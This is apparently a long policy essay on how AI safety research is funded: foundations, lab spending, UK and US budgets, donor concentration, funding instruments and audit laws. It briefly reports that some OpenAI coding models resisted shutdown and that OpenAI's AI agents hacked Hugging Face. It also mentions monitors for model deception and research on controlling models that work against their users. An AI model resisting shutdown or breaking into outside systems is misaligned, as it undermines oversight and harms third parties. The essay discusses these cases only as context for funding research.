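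Nobody can say exactly what share of the safety budget went to interpretability. It made up 24% of the lab papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, but their count covers only three companies and gives a short paper the same weight as a project costing millions. Supporters of the long-term work say that scientists often can't predict what basic research will be good for. Number theory, for example, had few practical uses until it became the basis of modern encryption. Google DeepMind accepts that some interpretability research should be done without a predictable use, but thinks researchers already do more of it than its value justifies because they enjoy it.

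### What outsiders still can't study

Labs have less reason to help other people look inside their models. Palisade, a nonprofit, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even after researchers clarified the instructions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team couldn't investigate why, because OpenAI doesn't release those models' weights. If one of the world's best-equipped interpretability teams can't study a rival's model, university researchers can't either.

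OpenAI's November agreements give some outsiders more access, but on OpenAI's terms. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. It may hesitate to embarrass an AI developer because it wants to keep selling to them.

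Public money could pay for independent tests of interpretability tools. If a lab says a monitor reads a model's activations well enough to catch deception, someone outside the lab should measure how often it misses. Much of this research is possible on open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and some trained translators for popular open models, and Google DeepMind points out that simple methods such as probes need much less computing power. A small grant can therefore fund more research, but tests on open models can't show whether a monitor works on a closed model that behaves differently.

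### Models simple enough to read

The boom in interpretability has done very little for defendants whom courts assess with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that courts and hospitals should stop trying to explain complicated models after the fact and use models that people can understand from the start. An explanation of a complicated model only approximates how the model works, so it will sometimes be wrong about why a person got their score.

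Rudin and her colleagues used ProPublica's data from Broward County to show what this could look like. Their model predicts that police will arrest someone again within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three priors at any age. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check it in a few seconds. The rule may still be unfair, since it treats young men more harshly than young women and relies on arrest records, but a defense lawyer can see both problems and argue about them.

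Goodfire's $150 million won't fund this kind of work, and its tools solve a problem that a three-line rule doesn't have. A company also can't charge much for a rule that any county could copy from a published paper, while a secret formula with 137 questions is easier to sell. Simple models can therefore lack private funding even though they cost little to build. They need money mostly for local testing and for training court staff, and a court has to be willing to switch.

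Models that are readable by design also won't work everywhere. Google DeepMind has seen some progress on large ones, but no sign that they will become cheap enough to replace frontier models. A short list of rules can't match a face to a photo or summarize a witness statement, so police forces that use AI for those tasks will still need outside audits.

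## How much money is there now, and where does it go?

The largest charitable funder now gives about $1 billion a year to AI safety. People still sometimes say that the whole world spends about $100 million a year, which was a reasonable estimate a few years ago.

Donors gave AI safety around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. These totals come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and cover technical safety research, security and field-building (training people and starting organizations). In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

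Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of models that might work against their users, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress, is due to get $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient gave it in the previous four years.

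Grants like these last several years, so the field won't spend all of 2026's commitments in 2026. Totals also depend on what people count. 80,000 Hours puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at over $400 million instead of $351 million, probably because it counts other grants, such as those for policy work.

Coefficient also funds global health, animal welfare and other causes. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that it directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, expects about $2 billion for 2026. AI safety's share of that giving has therefore grown from about a third to about half.

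### The other funders

Other foundations are growing quickly too. The table gives their AI safety funding in millions of dollars. Most of the 2026 figures are plans or rough estimates made in August from public announcements.

| Funder | Who is behind it | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna | 351 | Over 1,000 (planned) |
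| Longview Philanthropy | An adviser to wealthy donors | Over 60 | 350 (estimate) |
| OpenAI Foundation | The nonprofit that controls OpenAI | 0 | 250 (estimate) |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit | 30 (estimate) | 100 (planned) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | 35 | 20–40 (planned) |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 (estimate) |
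| Lightcone Commons | A new fund with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 20 (estimate) |
| Manifund | A website where donors make grants in public | 6 | 6 (estimate) |
| BlueDot Impact | A training organization | 0 | 4 (planned) |

The rows add up to about $500 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. The true totals are a little lower because some funders give money to each other. The Longview figure for 2026 is especially uncertain because it is double the roughly $177 million that Longview seems to have directed in the first half of the year.

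If these figures are roughly right, Coefficient's share of the money has fallen from about 70% to a little over half. But the three largest funders still provide about 90%, so most of the field depends on the judgment of a few dozen people.

Coefficient Giving itself describes the risks of this in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It admits that it was slow to recognize that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable. A smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some of that research. Coefficient's main donors also turn down some groups for reasons other than quality. For example, conservative groups that work on AI policy may not suit them, and a European policy group may have more influence if its money comes from Europe.

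Many organizations also want to get less than half of their money from any one donor. A group with that rule and $1 million from other donors can accept only about $1 million from Coefficient Giving, so each dollar from a new donor may let it accept another from Coefficient. For these reasons, Coefficient estimated in October 2025 that the grants it recommended to other donors did two to five times as much good per dollar as its main donors' next-best grants. Coefficient has an interest in attracting donors, and the advantage may now be smaller because most of the recent growth came after the estimate.

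The same article called the field "profoundly underfunded" and estimated that climate philanthropy was about 20 times larger. That ratio has probably fallen below ten since then. The climate comparison, like the one with capabilities spending, was always weak evidence of a shortage.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could eventually give more than all the other funders combined. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the largest American charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million during the year. It isn't legally a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American rule that generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their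 assets each year. Under that rule, it would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year.

The OpenAI Foundation's giving rose sharply in 2026. In March it pledged to grant $1 billion within a year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report.

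Much of that money is for things other than AI safety. The foundation's first $100 million program was for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes a separate program he runs, which was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. It covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The foundation hasn't said how it will divide the money among these areas. It expects to spend $25 billion on this program and on health research "in the years ahead", but has set no timetable.

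### What the labs spend on safety

The labs may spend more on safety than all the foundations do, but none of the leading labs seems to publish a total. Zaremba writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety, and OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it invests "heavily" in this research, but neither gives a number.

Even an honest lab would find it hard to put a figure on its safety budget. Suppose a lab spends $50 million on interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, $200 million on training its models with human feedback and $300 million on protecting its computers from thieves. Its safety budget is $50 million if it counts only the first item, $250 million if it adds human feedback and $550 million if it includes everything. Human feedback makes a chatbot both safer and easier to sell, so none of these totals is clearly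 wrong. The same researchers and chips may also do safety work one week and product work the next. A lab that wants to look responsible will probably choose a broad definition.

Promises are hard to check for the same reason. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team the next year, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. There was never a public account of how much the team received.

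Labs disclose some of their grants to outsiders, which are small by the labs' standards. In early 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the British government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors together put just over $10 million into another fund set up in 2023, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In November, OpenAI promised $2 million for research on AI and children, and the scientists will control their conclusions, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

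EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports a much larger offer from OpenAI and Anthropic, which will together provide up to £200 million in resources for a British biosecurity laboratory. These resources could include cash as well as access to models and computing power, which can cost a company less to provide than their market price.

### Public money in Britain

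The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs the Alignment Project. The project's first round awarded over £27 million to about 60 research teams in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some teams could also get free computing power.

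This program's £27 million (about $36 million at the time) was large by the standards of public funding for AI safety, but Coefficient had given Redwood Research the same amount in a single grant three months earlier. Only part of the £27 million was public money. OpenAI provided about a fifth of it, and other backers included Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and several charities.

In February the government said a second funding round would open in the summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says applications are closed and a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who planned to apply may have turned to private donors instead.

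More British money is going into defending the country against attacks. EconoTimes reports that in October the government assigned £415 million to four security programs, including £70 million for a center that deals with software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a national cyber defense program. The money could prevent a lot of harm from AI, but most of it probably won't pay for research on how models behave.

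### Public money in the United States

In the United States, the main question is how much public research money will survive. The National Science Foundation, or NSF, pays for university research in most fields outside medicine. In April the Trump administration asked Congress to cut its budget by 55%. Neither chamber's spending committee agreed to a cut that deep:

| Agency | 2026 budget | President's request for 2027 | House committee | Senate committee |
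|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion | $7 billion | $8.83 billion |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | $1.85 billion | $0.85 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion |

The NSF figures come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, published by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for research funding. The House committee passed its bill in May with every Democrat opposed, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The Senate committee released its own bill in mid-November. Congress hadn't reconciled the two bills by early December, and the temporary law funding the government was due to expire on December 11.

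The final NSF budget will probably be much closer to this year's than to the president's request. The administration asked for a 57% cut the year before, but lawmakers agreed on $8.8 billion, down slightly from $9.1 billion, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology includes CAISI, the government's center for testing AI. Proposed cuts to the institute's budget look larger than they are because the totals include local projects chosen by members of Congress. These projects account for $662 million this year and $275 million in the House bill, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026), *House panel reins in Trump’s proposed cuts to science funding*. Without them, the House would cut the institute's budget from about $1.19 billion to $1.03 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce,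 Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for the institute, which may exclude such projects.

It is unclear how any of this would affect AI safety research, a tiny and uncounted part of both budgets. The president's plan would concentrate NSF's remaining money on AI, quantum technology and a few other priorities, so AI research as a whole would probably lose less than other fields. But the plan would close the part of NSF that pays for social, behavioral and economic research. Studies of how judges use risk scores, or how chatbots affect lonely teenagers, could lose a natural source of funding. The Senate bill's accompanying report rejects the closure, while the House bill doesn't address it.

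Money that Congress approves may also reach researchers late or not at all. Stand Up for Science Foundation describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend their money, and the Senate bill would require more reporting on this. In July the White House released two documents that could change which scientists and projects get federal money, according to Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026). So a university lab can't count on a grant just because NSF's total budget is safe.

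### Catastrophes and everyday harms

Most of the new charitable money goes to research on catastrophic risks. Coefficient makes its AI grants as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives mostly to projects meant to prevent human extinction. Macroscopic Ventures funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems.

The largest effort aimed at more everyday problems is Humanity AI. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Omidyar Network and Mozilla, said they would spend $500 million on it over five years. It covers AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and security. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Only part of Humanity AI's money will go to audits and fairness research.

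| Source of money | Amount | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2026 | Mainly catastrophic risks |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $350 million in 2026 (estimate) | Mainly catastrophic risks |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | AI's effects on society |
| OpenAI Foundation's community fund | $50 million in 2026 | Helping local nonprofits explore AI |
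| UK systemic safety grants | Up to £4 million in total | Protecting infrastructure and public systems |
| US National Institute of Justice | $2.5 million | AI in criminal justice, including audits |
| OpenAI's child safety grant | $2 million | Research on AI and children |

According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the community fund gives 163 nonprofits an average of about $300,000 each to explore how AI could help with social services, the arts and local journalism. Supporting people whom AI harms isn't its main purpose. Recipients can spend the money as they like, so a local newsroom could use it to investigate a court's algorithm, as ProPublica did, but most will probably do something else. The British grants are closer to research on harms, though much of their focus is on systems such as power grids and financial markets. They fund 20 projects with up to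 £200,000 each, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

The table leaves out some money for work on everyday harms. Foundations such as Ford and MacArthur have their own grant programs, and both have supported the Algorithmic Justice League. Universities also pay the salaries of many professors who study bias. Nobody seems to have added all this up, so the real ratio could be well below ten to one.

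An equal split wouldn't necessarily be better, because testing an unreleased frontier model takes specialists and a great deal of computing power, while £4 million might be enough to audit every AI tool in active use in British criminal justice. A small part of the new money could therefore transform the study of everyday harms. One percent of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026 is four times the total funding in the National Institute of Justice's call for research on AI.

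### More money than people to spend it

Money is no longer the main limit on catastrophic-risk research. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. If that number hasn't changed much, each of them has to allocate $30 million to $60 million this year. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do.

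Grants take time because funders do more than read applications. To help start a new organization, a grantmaker may have to identify a gap, describe a project that would fill it, find someone able to lead it, and persuade that person to leave a well-paid job. Coefficient has moved toward this kind of work because some gaps it sees attract no good applications. It also closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up staff.

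One response has been to decide faster. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. When Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, wanted to set up an institute to get top mathematicians working on AI safety, Coefficient approved $10 million within 12 days of their first conversation. A fast decision can win over a founder who has another job offer, but it leaves less time to notice problems. It will take years to find out whether the 2026 grants were worse than earlier ones.

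80,000 Hours reports that other large funders are also short of grantmakers. It may overstate the shortage, because its evidence comes largely from people who are trying to hire and its main funder is Coefficient. Skeptics argue that several well-known safety organizations could each use another $10 million now, and that some funds manage with temporary reviewers who decide in a month or two. But a foundation may agree that such an organization would spend the money well and still prefer its other options, or it may not have had time to reassess the organization since its last grant.

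According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), charities have the talent to use AI wealth well, since 1.8 million American nonprofits already put about $600 billion a year in donations to work. This argument is weak for research on deceptive models, which nonprofits such as food banks can't do, but stronger for work on everyday harms. Legal aid groups, civil rights organizations and newsrooms already know the people algorithms affect, and many could hire a statistician next month if they had the money.

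Researchers and founders are also scarce, so more money may increase pay more than it increases research. Suppose 100 qualified researchers earn $300,000 each, or $30 million in total. Funders double the budget to $60 million, but only 20 more qualified people are available in the short run. If organizations compete for them until everyone earns $500,000, the field gets 20% more researchers for twice the money. In practice, some of the extra money would go to computing power, and higher pay could attract people from the labs, which is why Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to raise salaries. The gain for safety is smaller if those recruits were already doing safety research at a lab.

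Coefficient Giving argues for spending quickly anyway because it expects much more money to arrive within a few years, and organizations need time to hire and learn. A group that grows from 20 people to 60 now will be able to use a donation in 2028 that would have been too large for it at 20. Some of this year's money therefore prepares the field to use more later, and it could be worthwhile even if it funds relatively little research at first.

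### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

The expected money would come mainly from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both planning in September to go public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Fortune (2026) cites a lower estimate of about $300 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that donors would give away around $40 billion a year if they spent 10% of Ransohoff's total each year.

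That figure covers every cause, from malaria to the arts, and is only about 6% of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. If 5% of it went to AI safety, the field's funding would rise by $2 billion a year and more than double. Nobody knows what the share will be. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much Coefficient would receive, because Anthropic's donors will each make their own choices.

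*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. In July, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood relies heavily on funding from Coefficient, which hopes to receive money from Anthropic's shareholders. If AI shares collapsed, the next investigator might have less money just as the labs were trying to cut costs.

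Even the older donors aren't well protected. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is now one of the biggest spenders on AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. Coefficient has started to raise money more widely, and Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that over $200 million of the money Coefficient directed in 2025 came from donors other than Moskovitz and herself. But many of the new donors probably made their money in technology too.

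Suppose a donor has $10 billion, of which $8 billion is in AI shares, and gives away 10% a year. If the shares lose half their value, the donor has $6 billion left and the annual gift falls from $1 billion to $600 million. AI safety has already had a shock like this. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, was one of its largest donors until his company failed in 2022. That failure involved fraud, but an honest donor can also run out of money. His fund left grants unpaid, and some groups later had to return money. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) notes that effective altruism is still dealing with the consequences.

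AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, including a $1 trillion loss on October 30, and kept falling in November. This doesn't necessarily mean less safety funding next year. The OpenAI Foundation currently gives away so little of its $167 billion that it could lose half and still pay out $1 billion a year for decades. Some donors also have more money than they can place because there are too few grantmakers. The bigger risk is to donations that depend on future stock listings. If a listing is delayed or raises much less than expected, employees who planned to give away their shares may have little to give, and organizations that expanded in expectation of that money would have to shrink.

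One reply is that a smaller annual safety budget could be enough if AI slows down. If investors sell because models have stopped improving, dangerous abilities will arrive later and researchers will have more time to prepare.

Share prices can fall while AI keeps improving, just as the internet kept growing after the dot-com crash. Competition might push the price of AI services down to what they cost to run, or lenders might refuse to finance more data centers after the existing ones have made models very capable. A slowdown also wouldn't help people harmed by existing systems. A county that uses a faulty risk score today will probably keep using it after a crash.

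## Should governments or foundations fill the gaps, and how?

The case for public money depends on four claims: that companies leave valuable research undone, that officials can tell which research that is, that the government can pay for it without wasting the money, and that the benefit exceeds the cost. The argument fails if any of these is false. Someone who is 80% sure of each claim, and thinks they are independent, should be only about 41% sure of all four.

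### Are companies leaving valuable research undone?

The Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, doubts that AI research as a whole is underfunded when companies are spending so much, and suggests that they may turn out to have spent too much (Wallsten, Oh Lam and Lovin, 2025, *Comments filed with the Office of Science and Technology Policy*).

Watney had answered this objection before Congress in 2023 by distinguishing how much money is spent from what research it funds. A company can spend $100 billion on data centers and nothing on testing whether its chatbot gives some patients worse advice than others. Wallsten and colleagues also support public money for universities and federal laboratories because everyone else benefits from the results, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

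The claim is weakest for research that customers will pay for or that foundations already support.

### Can officials choose well?

Wallsten and colleagues warn against "picking winners," or trying to choose the right technology and push development toward it. They think governments are usually bad at this and can distort private investment. In interpretability, for example, sparse autoencoders looked like the best tool at the end of 2023. An agency that had committed to fund them for ten years would now be tied to a method that disappointed Google DeepMind within about a year.

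Officials can avoid some of this risk by choosing a problem and leaving the solution open. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, tests face recognition software that companies submit and publishes a ranking, so it doesn't have to guess which design will work best. Even critics of picking winners support public spending on measurement. Watney wants similar public rankings for bias and inaccuracy, and Wallsten and colleagues want NIST to develop measurements for AI.

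Basic research requires more judgment because nobody can rank results that don't exist yet. An agency can pay for several competing approaches and drop those that miss their targets. DARPA supported early neural networks, but it also spent heavily on expert systems that soon went out of fashion. Such spending can still be worth the money if the successes are large enough. Ending the failures is the hard part, because programs acquire researchers and politicians who want them to continue.

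Officials also hear most from people who want funding. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, recommended federal "grand challenges" in areas where private investment is unlikely to secure American leadership. But *MITRE Response to 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI*, by Garris, Robbins and colleagues, lists semiconductors, biotechnology and cybersecurity among these areas, and all three attract a lot of private money. MITRE's proposal for research on repeatable ways to find and manage the risks of AI systems fits the economic argument better.

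### Can a government pay for it well?

Even a well-chosen program can fail if the money arrives late or stops early. A PhD takes about five years, but in less than two years the National Institute of Justice delayed its call for AI research and removed fairness from its aims. This unreliability is probably the weakest point in the case for public money in the United States at the moment. Britain's Alignment Project shows that a government can run a serious safety fund, but also that such a fund can pause quickly.

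Watney suggested that agencies invite technical experts from companies to help judge proposals, since they often know which ideas will work. But these experts may also favor research that their employers want, so an agency would need to keep them out of some decisions. Watney also recommended flexible contracts under Other Transaction Authority, which frees an agency from many of the usual purchasing rules. The National Science Foundation already had this power in 2023, but Watney said agencies often hesitate to use such powers creatively unless Congress pushes them.

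### Does public money replace private money?

Public money achieves little if a company would have paid for the same research, a problem economists call crowding out. But a public discovery may also lead companies to spend more of their own money by giving them ideas worth developing, which is called crowding in.

These effects are hard to measure because governments often fund industries that are already growing. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) addressed this by using changes in defense research funding, which governments often make for military reasons largely unrelated to an industry's commercial prospects. Across industries in many rich countries and firms in France, a 10% increase in government-funded research led, on average, to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm.

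The percentages can mislead because they apply to different totals. If the government spends $10 million on a field and companies spend $50 million, an extra $1 million of public money would bring in $2.5 million to $3 million of private money. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI industry invested more than $340 billion worldwide in 2021, while US agencies gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research. By the same calculation, adding 10%, or $150 million, to the public figure would attract at least $17 billion from companies, which is absurd. The two totals cover different places and kinds of spending, but the main problem is that the estimate comes from industries where public money was a much larger share of the total.

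Medical research provides a second test. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores grant applications and funds them in order until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so a research area gets a windfall when more of its borderline applications are funded than expected. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses these windfalls to estimate that an extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. That figure already accounts for any research that companies dropped in response. About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted.

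ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) cites one study that estimated that $1 of public money given to firms produces $1.70 of research, with the firms adding 70 cents of their own. Most of the other studies it summarizes found that $1 spent in universities or government laboratories attracts 10 to 30 cents from companies. ITIF favors more federal research, but the 10-to-30-cent range supports that view less strongly than some of the estimates above.

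Together these studies suggest that public research funding in general is unlikely to crowd out private funding on a large scale. Safety research could be different, because a drug company can turn an NIH discovery into a product, while an AI company may have no way to profit from a better audit of court software. In that case public money would neither attract private money nor replace any. Crowding out is most likely where labs already want the result, as with monitors for their own agents.

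Funding that replaces private money can still do some good, because a university may publish a method that a lab would have kept secret. A funder who suspects that a company would do the work anyway should at least insist on publication.

### Is the benefit worth the cost?

Each dollar the government spends on research costs the economy more than a dollar, because taxes discourage some useful work and investment. If the full cost is $1.30, a $10 million program has to produce at least $13 million in benefits to be worth funding. It also has to do more good than other uses of the money, such as vaccines or road repairs.

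For some small projects, a funder can roughly check this in advance. Suppose a $150,000 audit persuades a county to stop holding 50 harmless defendants for 30 days each, and a day in jail costs the county $100. The county saves $150,000 in jail costs, not counting the harm to defendants from losing jobs and time with their children. Funders can't do the same check for research on catastrophic risk, where Jones's estimates of the right amount to spend ranged from nothing to a large share of GDP.

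Safety research can also do harm by making AI more capable sooner, as human-feedback training did. If a profitable method would have appeared within a few months anyway, a grant for it does little of this harm, but it also does little good, because the safety benefit would have arrived within those months too.

This gives funders a reason to prefer projects whose safety benefit nobody can sell. For example, an audit of a court's risk score doesn't make language models more powerful. Interpretability is a harder case, since Goodfire's work for OpenAI could make training more efficient. A funder worried about speeding up training could pay for tests of whether a monitor catches deception and leave work on better training methods to the labs. It could also agree with the researchers, before they start, on who will see any results that would help an attacker.

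### Do foundations have an advantage?

Foundations face the same questions, but their supporters claim that they act faster than governments, take more risks and don't depend on politicians.

Foundations are faster than governments. Coefficient Giving, for example, approved the mathematics institute in 12 days. But speed matters much less for a ten-year program of basic research, where grantees mainly need to know that the money will still be there in year eight.

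Foundations can also fund projects that would be politically risky for a government, because no opposition party will attack a foundation if nine out of ten fail. Coefficient Giving took this kind of risk when it supported interpretability research early on. But this freedom makes it hard for anyone to stop a foundation when it is wrong. Ten grants based on the same belief about AI also spread a foundation's risk much less than ten independent grants would.

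Independence is the weakest of the three claims. Foundations don't need votes, but AI safety's donors depend heavily on technology wealth.

Critics worry that a few donors with similar beliefs decide what the field studies. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes this problem in political advocacy. Washington has only a handful of AI safety groups for newly rich lab employees to support, and most follow the same strategy. When two members of Congress presented a draft law that combined stronger federal safety rules with limits on state AI laws, prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against one of its sponsors. Leicht liked the draft and admits to some bias.

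Something similar could happen in AI safety research, where three funders provide most of the charitable money, although Leicht's evidence isn't about research. A scientist who thinks all three are wrong about which risks matter has few other places to apply for funding, and students can see which topics lead to jobs.

The defense is that these donors paid for research on catastrophic risks when almost nobody else would. Every funder also needs some view of what matters, and governments have agendas of their own. Cutting the donors' money would shrink the field without making it more varied. Adding funders with different beliefs would do more to vary the research, and a government could help by supporting good projects that the main foundations have turned down.

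Money from AI companies needs stricter rules. The scientists who receive OpenAI's child safety grant control their conclusions, but OpenAI chose the topic. A company could instead pay into a shared fund and let people with no stake in AI companies choose the questions. It should also commit the money for several years, because a fund that soon has to ask the same company for more may avoid research that would embarrass the company.

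### Which kind of payment solves which problem?

Governments and foundations can pay for research in several ways, and the best one depends on why the research isn't happening.

| Instrument | Problem it solves | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Researchers have a good idea that nobody will buy | The funder can't judge the proposals |
| Prize | The funder knows the goal but not who can reach it | Nobody can define success in advance, or entrants can't afford to try |
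| Advance purchase commitment | A useful product has no certain customer | Nobody knows yet what the product should look like |
| Shared computing | Academics lack chips | The research requires a company's private model or data |
| Focused research organization | A project is too big for a professor and too unprofitable for a start-up | The goal is still vague |
| Tax credit | Companies would do slightly more research if it were cheaper | The research would earn the company almost nothing |
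| Levy on labs | Every lab would benefit, but each waits for the others to pay | The labs control how the money is spent |

The lab that tests its model for fraud shows how a tax credit differs from a grant. It stops after $2 million of testing because a third million would earn it only $800,000. A 25% credit would cut the cost of that million to $750,000, so the lab would go ahead. The government would pay $750,000 in total, because the lab would claim the credit on all $3 million.

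The fourth million would also benefit society by more than it costs, but it would earn the lab only $300,000. To get the lab to spend it, the credit would have to exceed 70%, which would cost the government at least $2.8 million across all four million. A $1 million grant to an outside team for the same work would be much cheaper.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* mentions that the law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation have proposed tax incentives for AI safety. Any such incentive would need a strict definition of safety research. Otherwise, a lab could claim it for the human-feedback training it needs to sell its chatbot.

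Prizes need a target that judges can check. A foundation could offer $5 million to the first team that trains an accurate model on 3,000 patient records with a differential privacy epsilon of 1. Judges would have no such test for a prize for explaining how a language model works.

In an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets certain standards. Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Counties could do the same on a small scale by promising to buy an audit every year for five years. An auditing firm could then hire statisticians without worrying about losing its only customer.

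A focused research organization is a temporary nonprofit that works like a start-up, with a full-time team and a defined goal. One such organization started in 2023 to develop Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A similar team could build and maintain privacy software for hospitals and local governments. A professor's students would graduate before finishing it, and a company would earn little from it because these customers have small budgets.

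Shared computing could help academics study large models. Klyman and colleagues report that academics who have access to AI chips typically have one to eight. In one week of 2024, Princeton announced it would buy 300 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Governments can narrow this gap, as Switzerland has done by offering academics more than 10,000 such chips at its national supercomputing center. However, more chips wouldn't give academics access to the weights of ChatGPT or Claude. Klyman and colleagues also wrote their brief for a Stanford institute that could benefit from government spending on shared computing.

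A levy could fund a $10 million safety method that would be worth $3 million to each of five labs, but that no lab would pay for alone. Charging each lab $2 million would cover the cost, and none could avoid paying. A levy of 0.1% on what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on capital projects in 2026 would raise about $720 million, not far below what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. The income would fall if the boom ended, so it would be sensible for the government to save some of it.

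Companies that pay a levy often want to control or abolish it. British farmers pay compulsory levies for research that helps their whole industry, but in 2021 growers of potatoes and other vegetables voted to end theirs. AI labs would have much more money than those growers to campaign against a levy.

### Making companies buy audits

A government can also require companies to pay for outside checks. New York City has done this since July 2023 for software that employers use in hiring and promotion. Under its Local Law 144, an independent auditor must test the software for racial and gender bias each year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

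The auditor calculates an impact ratio. If the software selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 42 ÷ 50, or 0.84. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination cases. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law doesn't require an employer to do anything when an audit finds a disparity.

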